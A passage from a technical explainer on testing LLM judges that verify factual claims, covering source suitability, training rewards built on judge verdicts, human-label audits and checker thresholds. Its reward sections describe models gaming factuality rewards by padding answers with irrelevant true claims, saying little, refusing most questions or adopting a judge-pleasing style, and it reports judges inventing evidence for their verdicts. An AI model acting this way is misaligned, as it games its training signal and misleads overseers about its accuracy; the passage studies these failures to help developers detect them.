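| The type of source is unsuitable for the subject | A personal blog cited on a medical question | 27.1% |
| The source's purpose conflicts with the question | A promotional page cited on a factual question | 5.1% |

A support checker can catch a distorted source, but it will pass a citation to a blog that makes the claim. At least 22% of all the citations represented their source faithfully but failed on suitability or purpose, which is nearly a third of the citations a perfect support checker would have passed.

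The models that represented their sources most faithfully did not choose the most suitable sources. Claude Haiku distorted its source in 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. GPT-5 distorted its source in 42.3% of citations, but only 8.0% were to unsuitable sources. Models from the same company cited similar kinds of pages, and differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability. The search system behind a model therefore probably affects the suitability of its sources more than the model does.

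All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. A reader who saw only the conclusions couldn't have told which answers had the better evidence.

Seo and colleagues studied answers rather than judges, but a judge that searches the web will find the same kinds of pages. If a seller's blog makes a false claim about a supplement, and an assistant repeats it, the judge may find the blog and mark the claim "supported". The risk is greatest on medical, financial and similar high-stakes questions, where the share of unsuitable sources was nearly double that on other questions for most of the models.

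The exact rates depend on how the study defined suitability. It scored the type of source for each subject, so a blog by a leading cardiologist would get the same score as any other medical blog. Expert panels largely agreed with these scores, but they also rated types of source rather than individual pages. The researchers chose communities where companies have a reason to influence opinion. They could retrieve the pages for only 63% of the citations, and they argue that the true rates are higher because many of the missing pages were forums. This is plausible for suitability but less clear for distortion.

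The judge can record the publisher and type of every page it relies on, so that readers can see when a "supported" verdict rests entirely on company pages and blogs. A developer can require a stronger source for medical, legal and financial claims, and have the judge return "not enough information" if it finds only weak ones. The rule has to depend on the claim, because a company's website is a good source for the price of its product but not for whether the product works.

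### Reasons the judge invents

A judge may cite evidence in its explanation that it never found, as happened in 13 of the 100 wrong verdicts examined in the SAGE experiments. The explanation may also leave out what affected the verdict. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the explanation can't have influenced it.

Ye and colleagues found that judges sometimes said they preferred an answer because of its citations, even when the citations were fake. In other cases, telling a judge that an answer had been revised changed the score, but the judge's explanation stayed much the same and never mentioned the revision. The evidence for this kind of hidden influence comes mostly from individual cases. On average, telling judges about a revision moved scores by less than 0.3 points, and it lowered them for two of the six judges.

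A judge may also give less weight to correctness than its instructions suggest. Feuer and colleagues told a GPT-4o-mini judge to consider correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then altered one model's answers. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is uneven, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error was a single statement, but 13% is still a smaller penalty than the instructions would lead a reader to expect.

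One safeguard is to make the judge quote the passage it relies on and then check the quotation.

1. For every "supported" or "refuted" verdict, the judge copies the exact passage and names the page it came from.
2. A program searches the saved text of that page for the passage. If the passage isn't there, the program discards the verdict and the judge tries again.
3. A separate support checker sees only the claim and the passage, with a few surrounding sentences, and decides whether the passage justifies the verdict.
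4. If the checker disagrees with the judge, a person reviews the claim.

The text search in step 2 detects invented quotations with little compute and no language model. It can't detect when the judge has misread a real passage, as in the Marconi example. Step 3 gives the system a second chance to catch such misreadings.

In the Hosho study of judges with and without source documents, requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint modestly reduced false alarms. This is the closest measurement of the gain from quoting and checking whole passages, but that gain could be larger or smaller.

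A genuine quotation doesn't prove that the quoted passage determined the verdict, and the judge may have ignored a better passage that contradicts the claim. Asking the judge for the strongest evidence on both sides makes such omissions easier to spot. A "not enough information" verdict has no passage to quote, so the judge should list its queries and the pages it opened.

### Using the judge's verdicts as a training reward

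In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from a verifying judge, the model should learn to make fewer false statements. But it may also find other ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking.

A model rewarded for precision can raise its score by saying very little or by adding true statements that don't answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an early version of their model, when asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

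To prevent this, they combined three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, both computed with a faster version of VeriScore. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

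The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
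| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Precision and detail together did very well on the number and share of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that the answers contained many general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term to precision alone raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points.

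The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 when the model was rewarded for precision alone, so this reward did not lead to thin answers here. The 1 added to T may be part of the reason, because it makes a single correct claim score 1/2 and fifty correct claims score 50/51, so the model still gains by writing more. Answers did become thinner when the researchers trained the model to imitate its own most precise answers, which cut the number of supported claims by about a quarter.

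The 23-point gain in precision may be overstated because the researchers used VeriScore in both training and testing. They ran it with a different model in each, which reduces this concern, but no human checked the results.

### Rewarding answers that contain no contradictions

A simpler reward gives no partial credit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0:

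reward = 1 if no retrieved document contradicts the answer, and 0 otherwise

The judge compares the answer with passages from up to ten saved web pages, without splitting the answer into claims. Training also penalises the model more as it drifts further from its original behaviour.

Suppose an answer contains nine supported claims and one that a document contradicts. The precision term in the previous formula is then 9/11, or 0.82. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the term rises to 19/21, or 0.90. The all-or-nothing reward is 0 in both cases, and the model can raise it only by removing or correcting the false claim.

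The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with two others. The last column gives scores from AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating from an LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
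| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

A judge without retrieved evidence gave the quality rating, and training on that rating made the long answers less accurate. The VeriScore reward and the all-or-nothing reward reduced unsupported claims by similar amounts, but only the VeriScore reward caused a large drop in quality. The description of the VeriScore reward includes no relevance term, so this comparison may not be a fair test of the combined reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues recommend.

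On biographies, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward made 13.6 claims per answer, down from 30.0, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. It had mostly learned to leave out incorrect claims. On PopQA, it declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

The model can exploit this reward by refusing every question or writing almost nothing. An answer that makes no claims can't contradict anything, so "I don't know" always earns 1. Only the penalty for drift keeps the model from doing this. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the model started giving very short, uninformative answers.

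The judge also accepts any claim that the retrieved pages don't mention, so a model could earn full marks for inventing details about an obscure person. This loophole doesn't seem to account for most of the results, because the tests counted unsupported claims as errors and the error rate still fell. But a developer who uses such a reward should test the model on obscure subjects.

The researchers also tried rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicts, and the model produced true but less relevant statements. When they rewarded a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model learned a writing style that the judge tended to rate highly.

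### A re-test of five training methods

Gains from this kind of training have been hard to reproduce. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results with the original model on two sets of short questions and two sets of long ones. No method was clearly better overall.

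The re-test is weak evidence against the individual methods because it used less training than the original papers and trained each model only once. Its attempt to reproduce *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used a tenth of the original training. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. A full run might have done much better.

The re-test gives clearer evidence about the rewards. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. One method's reward rated the original model's answers above those of the model trained with that reward. The reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because its precision term outweighed its relevance term. A model could exploit this reward by adding such claims, but the result doesn't show that the model trained with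 it had learned to do so. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of that model's biographies, the lowest share among the methods whose models wrote long answers.

Another method, KnowRL, shows how a reward can teach a model to refuse. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected reward for answering is

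2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This exceeds 1 only when *p* is above 2/3, so a model that is less sure than that scores better by declining. In some training runs, the model ended up refusing almost everything. The released KnowRL model also declined most SimpleQA questions, but its reported score still rose because the measure excluded declined questions.

How the researchers measured factuality often mattered more than which training method they used. When they checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the training methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, replacing the judge changed up to a third of the verdicts.

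A developer can detect most of these problems by tracking several measurements during training, because each way of exploiting the reward affects the measurements differently.

| What the model learns to do | Sign | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add true but irrelevant claims | Supported claims rise while the win rate falls | Count only claims that help to answer the question |
| Say very little | Precision rises while the number of claims falls | Strengthen the penalty for drift, and report the number of correct claims |
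| Decline too many questions | Accuracy on attempted questions rises while the total number of correct answers falls | Report both figures and the share of questions declined |
| Write in a style the judge favours | The training reward rises while a different judge's scores stay flat | Test with another judge, other evidence and human readers |

The judge and the evidence used for testing should differ from those used in training. Otherwise, the model may score well by exploiting the same mistakes it learned to exploit in training.

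## Testing the judge against human labels

The human labels used to test a verifying judge can be wrong, especially for long technical answers. A disagreement may therefore be the judge's mistake or the labeller's, and a good test measures both kinds of error.

1. Sample claims from the kind of answers the judge will grade, and note whether some types of claim are over-represented.
2. Plant known errors. Alter some true claims to make them false, and mix them in without telling the labellers which they are.
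3. Have people label the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and record the page and passage behind each label.
4. Examine the disagreements. Someone who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge should compare the evidence for each.
5. Recheck some of the agreements too, because the judge and the labeller may have made the same mistake.

### How experts did on their own

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had experts check research reports written by AI agents. The experts were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education who had each published as first author in their field. They wrote the research questions, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, so there were apparently only five experts.

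A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check, so the researchers sampled about 40 per report. They rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5 and drew three quarters of the sample from the top two levels. Within each level, they favoured claims that an automatic checker had flagged. This focused the experts' time on the most important errors, but it probably also gave the sample a higher error rate than the full reports.

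The 621 claims included 143 hidden test claims. The researchers created 120 false ones by altering sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, attaching the wrong citation or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow, cited statements that the researchers had confirmed. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. When they later saw the test claims and how the researchers had made them, they agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

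Working alone on reports they had chosen in their own fields, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Flagging every claim as false would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false. The other 23 were true, so between 33 and 56 of the experts' 56 mistakes were planted errors they missed. They therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors.

Fatigue may be part of the reason. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first few claims and then became less careful, so short batches may give better labels.

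### Auditing the disagreements

Huang and colleagues then ran three rounds of audits. In each round, an AI agent checked the claims. Where its verdict differed from the current label, the expert compared the evidence for both and decided whether to change the label. The agents became stronger from round to round.

| Round | Agent | Test claims labelled correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
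| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts alone | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | About 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the first round of labelling. A developer with less time could audit only some of the disagreements. When the researchers replayed the process, auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%, compared with 76.2% when they audited a quarter.

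The 90.9% is hard to interpret because so many of the test claims were false. Experts could have raised their score to as much as 84% just by flagging more claims. They scored higher than that, so they must have distinguished true claims from false ones to some extent. But all 13 remaining mistakes could be false alarms on the 23 true claims, which would be a false alarm rate of 57%. A hidden test should contain more true claims than this one, and the developer should report the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately.

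### Reviewers who defer to the model

A persuasive model can also lead a reviewer to change a correct label. Huang and colleagues tracked how often this happened. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of test claims in the first audit.

| Expert's first label | Agent's verdict | Correct after the audit | Wrong after the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
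| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The experts switched to the correct label in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the agent was right, and the agent misled them in 4 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong. So they were weighing the evidence, not just deferring to the agents. The researchers had told them that both they and the agents had made mistakes, but not how good each agent was.

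The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both the expert and the agent had got wrong. These made up more than half of the 28 remaining mistakes. An audit of disagreements can't find such errors, because nobody reviews claims on which the two agree.

The experts may have resisted this agent more easily because it was the weakest of the three. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its arguments for them may be more convincing. The sample of 23 cases is also too small for a reliable estimate. Less specialised reviewers may defer more. In the pilot, annotators working slightly outside their field often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

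Huang and colleagues plan to have AI agents do most of the future auditing, and to bring experts back once more than 5% of the labels have changed. The labels could gradually come to reflect the agents' mistakes. Hidden test claims with planted errors help detect this, but only if those errors resemble the mistakes the agents make.

A reviewer who sees only the judge's verdict has even less reason to object. In their study of when models should use tools, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o check claims with web search. Three annotators then saw its verdicts on the claims in 100 responses and marked whether they agreed. They endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts. The third annotator's agreement with the other two was close to what chance would produce, even though these high rates suggest an excellent judge.

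High raw agreement can easily coexist with a kappa near zero. Suppose one annotator endorses 99.7% of the verdicts and another endorses 92.1%, and both choose at random which ones to reject. The share on which they agree is then

0.997 × 0.921 + 0.003 × 0.079 = 0.918

Two people who never read the claims would therefore agree about 92% of the time. The low kappa measures the annotators' agreement with each other, so it means this exercise provides little evidence of whether GPT-4o was a good or poor judge. Wu and colleagues themselves call the exercise a limited check.

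Annotators should label the claims before they see the judge's verdicts. If they have to review existing verdicts, the developer can insert some that are deliberately wrong and count how many the annotators reject.

### DeepFact's verification agent

DeepFact-Eval, the agent in the second and third audits, is also a verifying judge that developers can use by itself. It reads the whole report to understand the claim in context, then writes as many as five search queries on different aspects of the claim. A cheaper model summarises the retrieved documents. Since a summary can leave out the decisive detail, the agent also asks specific follow-up questions about each document. It searches once more if the evidence is still insufficient, then gives a verdict with reasons.

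Huang and colleagues compared it with earlier systems on the 621 claims, using the labels from the final audit. They counted both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. The catch rates in the table are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. All the systems except the last use GPT-4.1.

| System | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Cost per claim |
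| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 77% | 63% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 76% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | – |

DeepFact-Eval and SAFE caught a similar share of the errors, but DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher because SAFE also flagged most of the supported claims. The search snippets SAFE uses rarely confirm a whole sentence from a research report. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted to check claims, passed nearly every claim.

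The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval in two ways. SAFE splits a sentence into small claims, and the researchers failed the whole sentence if SAFE found any claim unsupported, so SAFE had more chances to raise a false alarm. The experts had also revised the labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's reasons, but not SAFE's. DeepFact-Eval's lead may therefore be smaller on independent labels.

Checking ten related claims at once cut the cost by about 80% and lowered accuracy by only 7 points. But the share of errors caught fell from about 76% to 56%, so the cheaper version is a poor choice for finding errors. Without grouping claims, checking a report with 300 of them would cost about $350.

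### When the label is wrong

DeepFact-Eval at first appeared to do badly on ExpertQA, an older set of AI answers to experts' questions. The researchers tested it on 100 sentences that the original annotators had marked "definitely correct" and 100 marked "definitely incorrect". Its verdicts differed from 90 of the 200 labels, so its apparent accuracy was 55%, barely better than chance.

The researchers set aside 14 of the 90 sentences because they made no factual claim. One, for example, suggested that the user narrow the question. They then drew 30 of the other 76 at random and gave them to experts, who saw neither the original label nor the agent's verdict. The experts agreed with the agent on 28 and with the label on 2. One original label was "correct" for a sentence stating that in-memory databases do not save data to disk, although many do.

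If the same share held for all 76, about 71 of the 200 original labels would be wrong. This is strong evidence that errors in the labels, more than errors by the agent, kept the agent's agreement with them down to 55%. It is weaker evidence of the agent's accuracy, because the experts could use language models that may share the agent's mistakes, and nobody rechecked the 110 sentences on which the agent and the labels agreed.

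The agent did less well in disputes on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that includes the evidence behind each label. The agent disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the recorded evidence did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported, but the study behind the label had found only that common variants showed no convincing link. Experts compared the evidence on the other 17 without knowing which side was the agent's. They sided with the label on 6, with the agent on 4, and could not settle 7.

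Huang and colleagues estimate from this review that the agent's accuracy on SciFact was 94.7%, compared with 84.6% when scored against the original labels. The estimate treats the agent as right in all 12 cases where the label was poorly justified, although a label can be right even when its recorded evidence is weak. It also assumes that the agent was right as often on the unsettled cases as on the settled ones. A developer should report unsettled cases separately instead of counting them in favour of the agent or the original label.

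Other fact-checking benchmarks seem to have similar problems. Usmanova and colleagues sampled 40 apparent errors by fact-checking systems on four test sets and had two Claude models sort them. Both models classed 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. This figure is rough because the reviewers were language models and the agreement between them was only 0.55 (kappa). The researchers advise against reading much into differences of less than about five points on these test sets.

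### How OpenAI tests its factuality graders

AI companies also use verifying judges to measure how often their own models make factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used a language model with web access to extract and check the claims in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People independently assessed the same claims and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. Using this grader, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning model had a 65% lower rate of false claims than its predecessor, o3.

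OpenAI was right to inspect the disagreements, and its conclusion is plausible given how many errors the experts in the DeepFact study missed. But 75% agreement is weak evidence by itself, because a grader that passes every claim would score higher if people considered fewer than 25% of the claims false. The card's section on hallucinations does not report what share of the claims people considered false, how many disagreements OpenAI inspected, or whether the inspectors knew which verdicts came from the grader. People also assessed only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the test could not reveal errors in claims that the grader did not extract.

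OpenAI has since changed its main factuality test. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

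Neither card's hallucination section describes the grader or reports how often it agrees with people. The GPT-5.6 card's alignment section notes that the judge used to detect fabricated facts has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms.

User reports are a cheap source of human labels from real conversations, and checking for a known error is easier than searching a whole answer for unknown ones. But users notice only some errors and sometimes flag correct statements. The conversations also over-represent questions that earlier models got wrong, which may make a newer model look better by comparison. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

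### Labels with a date, a source and a level of importance

A label is easier to check and reuse if it records when the claim was true and which sources counted as evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* introduces JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set from October 2026 that records both. It has 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so each label applies to a stated date.

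Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages and recorded the passage they relied on. The pages came from 1,397 approved domains, including government, news and company sites. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites to avoid leaked verdicts. Labelling cost about $7.50 per claim.

If only one annotator found evidence for or against a claim, that annotator's judgment set the label. This makes sense because a single good passage can settle a claim, but it also lets one person's misreading determine the label. Two other annotators relabelled 50 claims using the recorded passages, and all three sets of labels matched for 94% of the claims. This shows that people read the passages in the same way, but not whether a better source would have changed the verdict.

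About a third of the claims used to test the models have the label "not enough information", which means the approved pages did not show whether they were true or false. A judge that searches the whole web may find the missing evidence and still be marked wrong. To avoid this, a developer can give the judge only the approved pages or have a person review any new evidence it finds.

The annotators also marked whether each claim directly answered the question or only added related information. The table shows the accuracy of six models when given the text of the page the annotators used.

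| Model | All claims | Claims that answer the question | Related information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |

All six models were 4 to 12 points less accurate on the claims that mattered most, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them. The mix of labels was nearly the same in both groups of claims, so it doesn't explain the gap. The gap is possibly because the questions came from misleading posts, so a direct answer has to address the disputed point.

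Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but it was the least accurate of the four best models on direct answers. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because related information outnumbered direct answers by about 2.5 to 1. If a wrong answer to the main question is worse than a wrong detail, the developer should report accuracy on direct answers and related information separately.

The results also depended on the judge's inputs. The four open models became much less accurate when they were also given the question and the full answer, because they marked too many claims as supported. LLM-jp-4 marked 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and the decisive passage, and 93% when also given the rest of the answer. The results for the two commercial models changed much less. The models' macro F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 when they had the decisive passage, and from 0.46 to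 0.71 when they had to find the evidence among up to ten pages. A developer should therefore test a judge with the same inputs it will have in use.

### Testing on more than one kind of claim

A judge that does well on one subject may do badly on another. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues compared fact-checking systems on four test sets. The table gives their macro F1 scores. Sanctuary and AIC CTU were the top two entries in a 2025 fact-checking contest based on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims from fact-checking websites. The word-based classifier is a simple statistical model that takes only the claim as input.

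| System | AVeriTeC (web claims) | SciFact (scientific claims) | ClimateCheck (social media posts) | ClimateFEVER (climate claims) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctuary | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AIC CTU | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search results | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Word-based classifier | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Sanctuary scored 0.70 on scientific claims and 0.31 on social media posts. The word-based classifier scored almost twice as high on the posts, probably because their wording gives away many of the labels. Running a simple classifier like this on a new test set is an easy way to find out whether a high score requires any fact-checking.

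The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. AIC CTU won the contest, whose official score depends partly on how closely a system's evidence matches the annotators'. In the re-test on AVeriTeC, AIC CTU again led on that score, 0.54 to 0.22, but Sanctuary gave the correct verdict more often, 71% of the time compared with 61%.

Usmanova and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, with the same prompt and different evidence. The samples were small, with 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck.

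| Evidence | Accuracy on AVeriTeC | Accuracy on ClimateCheck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A second search where needed | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Evidence chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

These results show that poor evidence can mislead even a strong judge. They may not apply to a good web search, because the search tested here matched words in a fixed collection of documents. The 81% without evidence may also overstate how well the model would do on new claims, because AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks that the model may have seen in training.

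Testing a judge once with its own search results and once with evidence chosen by people helps show where its errors come from. If accuracy rises sharply with the chosen evidence, as it did on AVeriTeC, the search needs improvement. If accuracy barely changes, the developer should first check how the judge reads the evidence and whether the labels are correct.

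## Setting a threshold and correcting the reported error rate

Developers can use human labels to choose a judge, to decide how readily it should flag a claim, and to estimate the true error rate from the rate it reports. The two rates can differ widely. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five support checkers on cited answers from the same AI systems. The share of citations classed as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending mainly on the checker.

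### The same citations, different error rates

Four open models in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answered research questions using the prompts of two literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and also in a simpler set-up without them. The 3% comes from the simpler set-up, so the full range slightly overstates the effect of the checker. On a fixed sample of 300 citations from the literature-review systems, three of the checkers flagged 4.3%, 6.7% and 17.7%, still a fourfold difference.

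The checkers also flagged different citations. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages. Agreement on flags is twice the number of citations that both checkers flagged, divided by the two checkers' combined number of flags.

| Pair of checkers | Flags by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
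| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The last column shows the highest agreement possible, which would occur if the stricter checker flagged every citation that the more lenient one did. AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI could not have agreed much more, because one flagged four times as many citations as the other. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations, but mostly different ones.

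Other comparisons show similar gaps between judges. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search feature against Reddit comments. MiniCheck classed 28.8% as unsupported and GPT-4o-mini 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. Newer judges also disagree. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, Granite-4.2-30B flagged hallucinations in 3.5% of one model's responses, and GPT-6.1 Sol in about 21.5% of the same responses.

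Two checkers can accept nearly the same share of claims and still disagree on many individual claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two checkers accepted 51% and 52% of 9,226 claims but gave the same verdict on only 74.9% of them.

### Why a stricter checker is not a better one

Goo and colleagues also tested the five checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages from SciFact. They report each checker's recall (the share of supported claims it accepts) and specificity (the share of unsupported claims it flags). The false alarm rate is 1 minus recall, and the catch rate is the same as specificity.

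| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 53.5% | 10.2% | 0.72 |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 91.6% | 50.4% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 54.0% | 0.69 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 95.8% | 70.1% | 0.63 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small model trained to tell whether one text follows from another | 97.2% | 75.2% | 0.61 |

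DeBERTa-NLI caught 31 more of the 71 unsupported claims than AttrScore-3B, but it also wrongly flagged 89 more of the 137 supported ones. The share of unsupported claims caught is not enough to judge a checker, because a useless checker that flagged every claim would catch them all.

Many checkers give each claim a score, and their strictness depends partly on the threshold, which is the score a claim needs to pass. Raising the threshold makes a checker stricter. AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI each scored a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one 87% to 90% of the time. Because they were about equally good at this, the three checkers raise similar numbers of false alarms when their thresholds are set to give the same catch rate. Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore-3B because it is cheap and runs on a single graphics processor.

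The prompt can also change how strict a checker is. With the researchers' preferred prompt, AttrScore-3B caught 48% of the unsupported claims in 802 other SciFact pairs and had a false alarm rate of 6%. With a standard prompt, it caught 72% and had a false alarm rate of 13%.

### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Goo and colleagues set the threshold with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples, called the calibration set, to limit future errors. The explanation below assumes that a high score means the passage probably supports the claim.

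1. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that the checker may miss.
2. Collect *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, and score each one with the checker.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold is the *k*th lowest score.
5. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

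With 99 unsupported citations and α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. The threshold is the 90th lowest score, and the checker should catch at least 90% of new unsupported citations.

To prove this, we add one new unsupported citation to the 99 old ones. If it comes from the same kind of data, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The checker flags it if its rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90/100. In general, the probability is k / (n + 1), and rounding *k* up makes it at least 1 − α. Ties don't lower this probability, because the checker also flags scores equal to the threshold.

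The formula uses *n* + 1 instead of *n* because the new citation also takes up a rank. This matters when there are few examples. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, the formula gave an average catch rate of 92.2% in Goo and colleagues' tests, while an uncorrected threshold gave 84.8%. With 200 examples, the difference was half a percentage point. The method needs at least 9 unsupported examples for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and the developer has to flag everything.

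### What the method guarantees

The guaranteed catch rate is an average over many possible calibration sets, so a threshold from one set may catch somewhat more or less. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of the catch rate is about α(1 − α) / (n + 2). For a 90% target, this gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 examples and 1 point with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes 1,000 examples as enough for most purposes.

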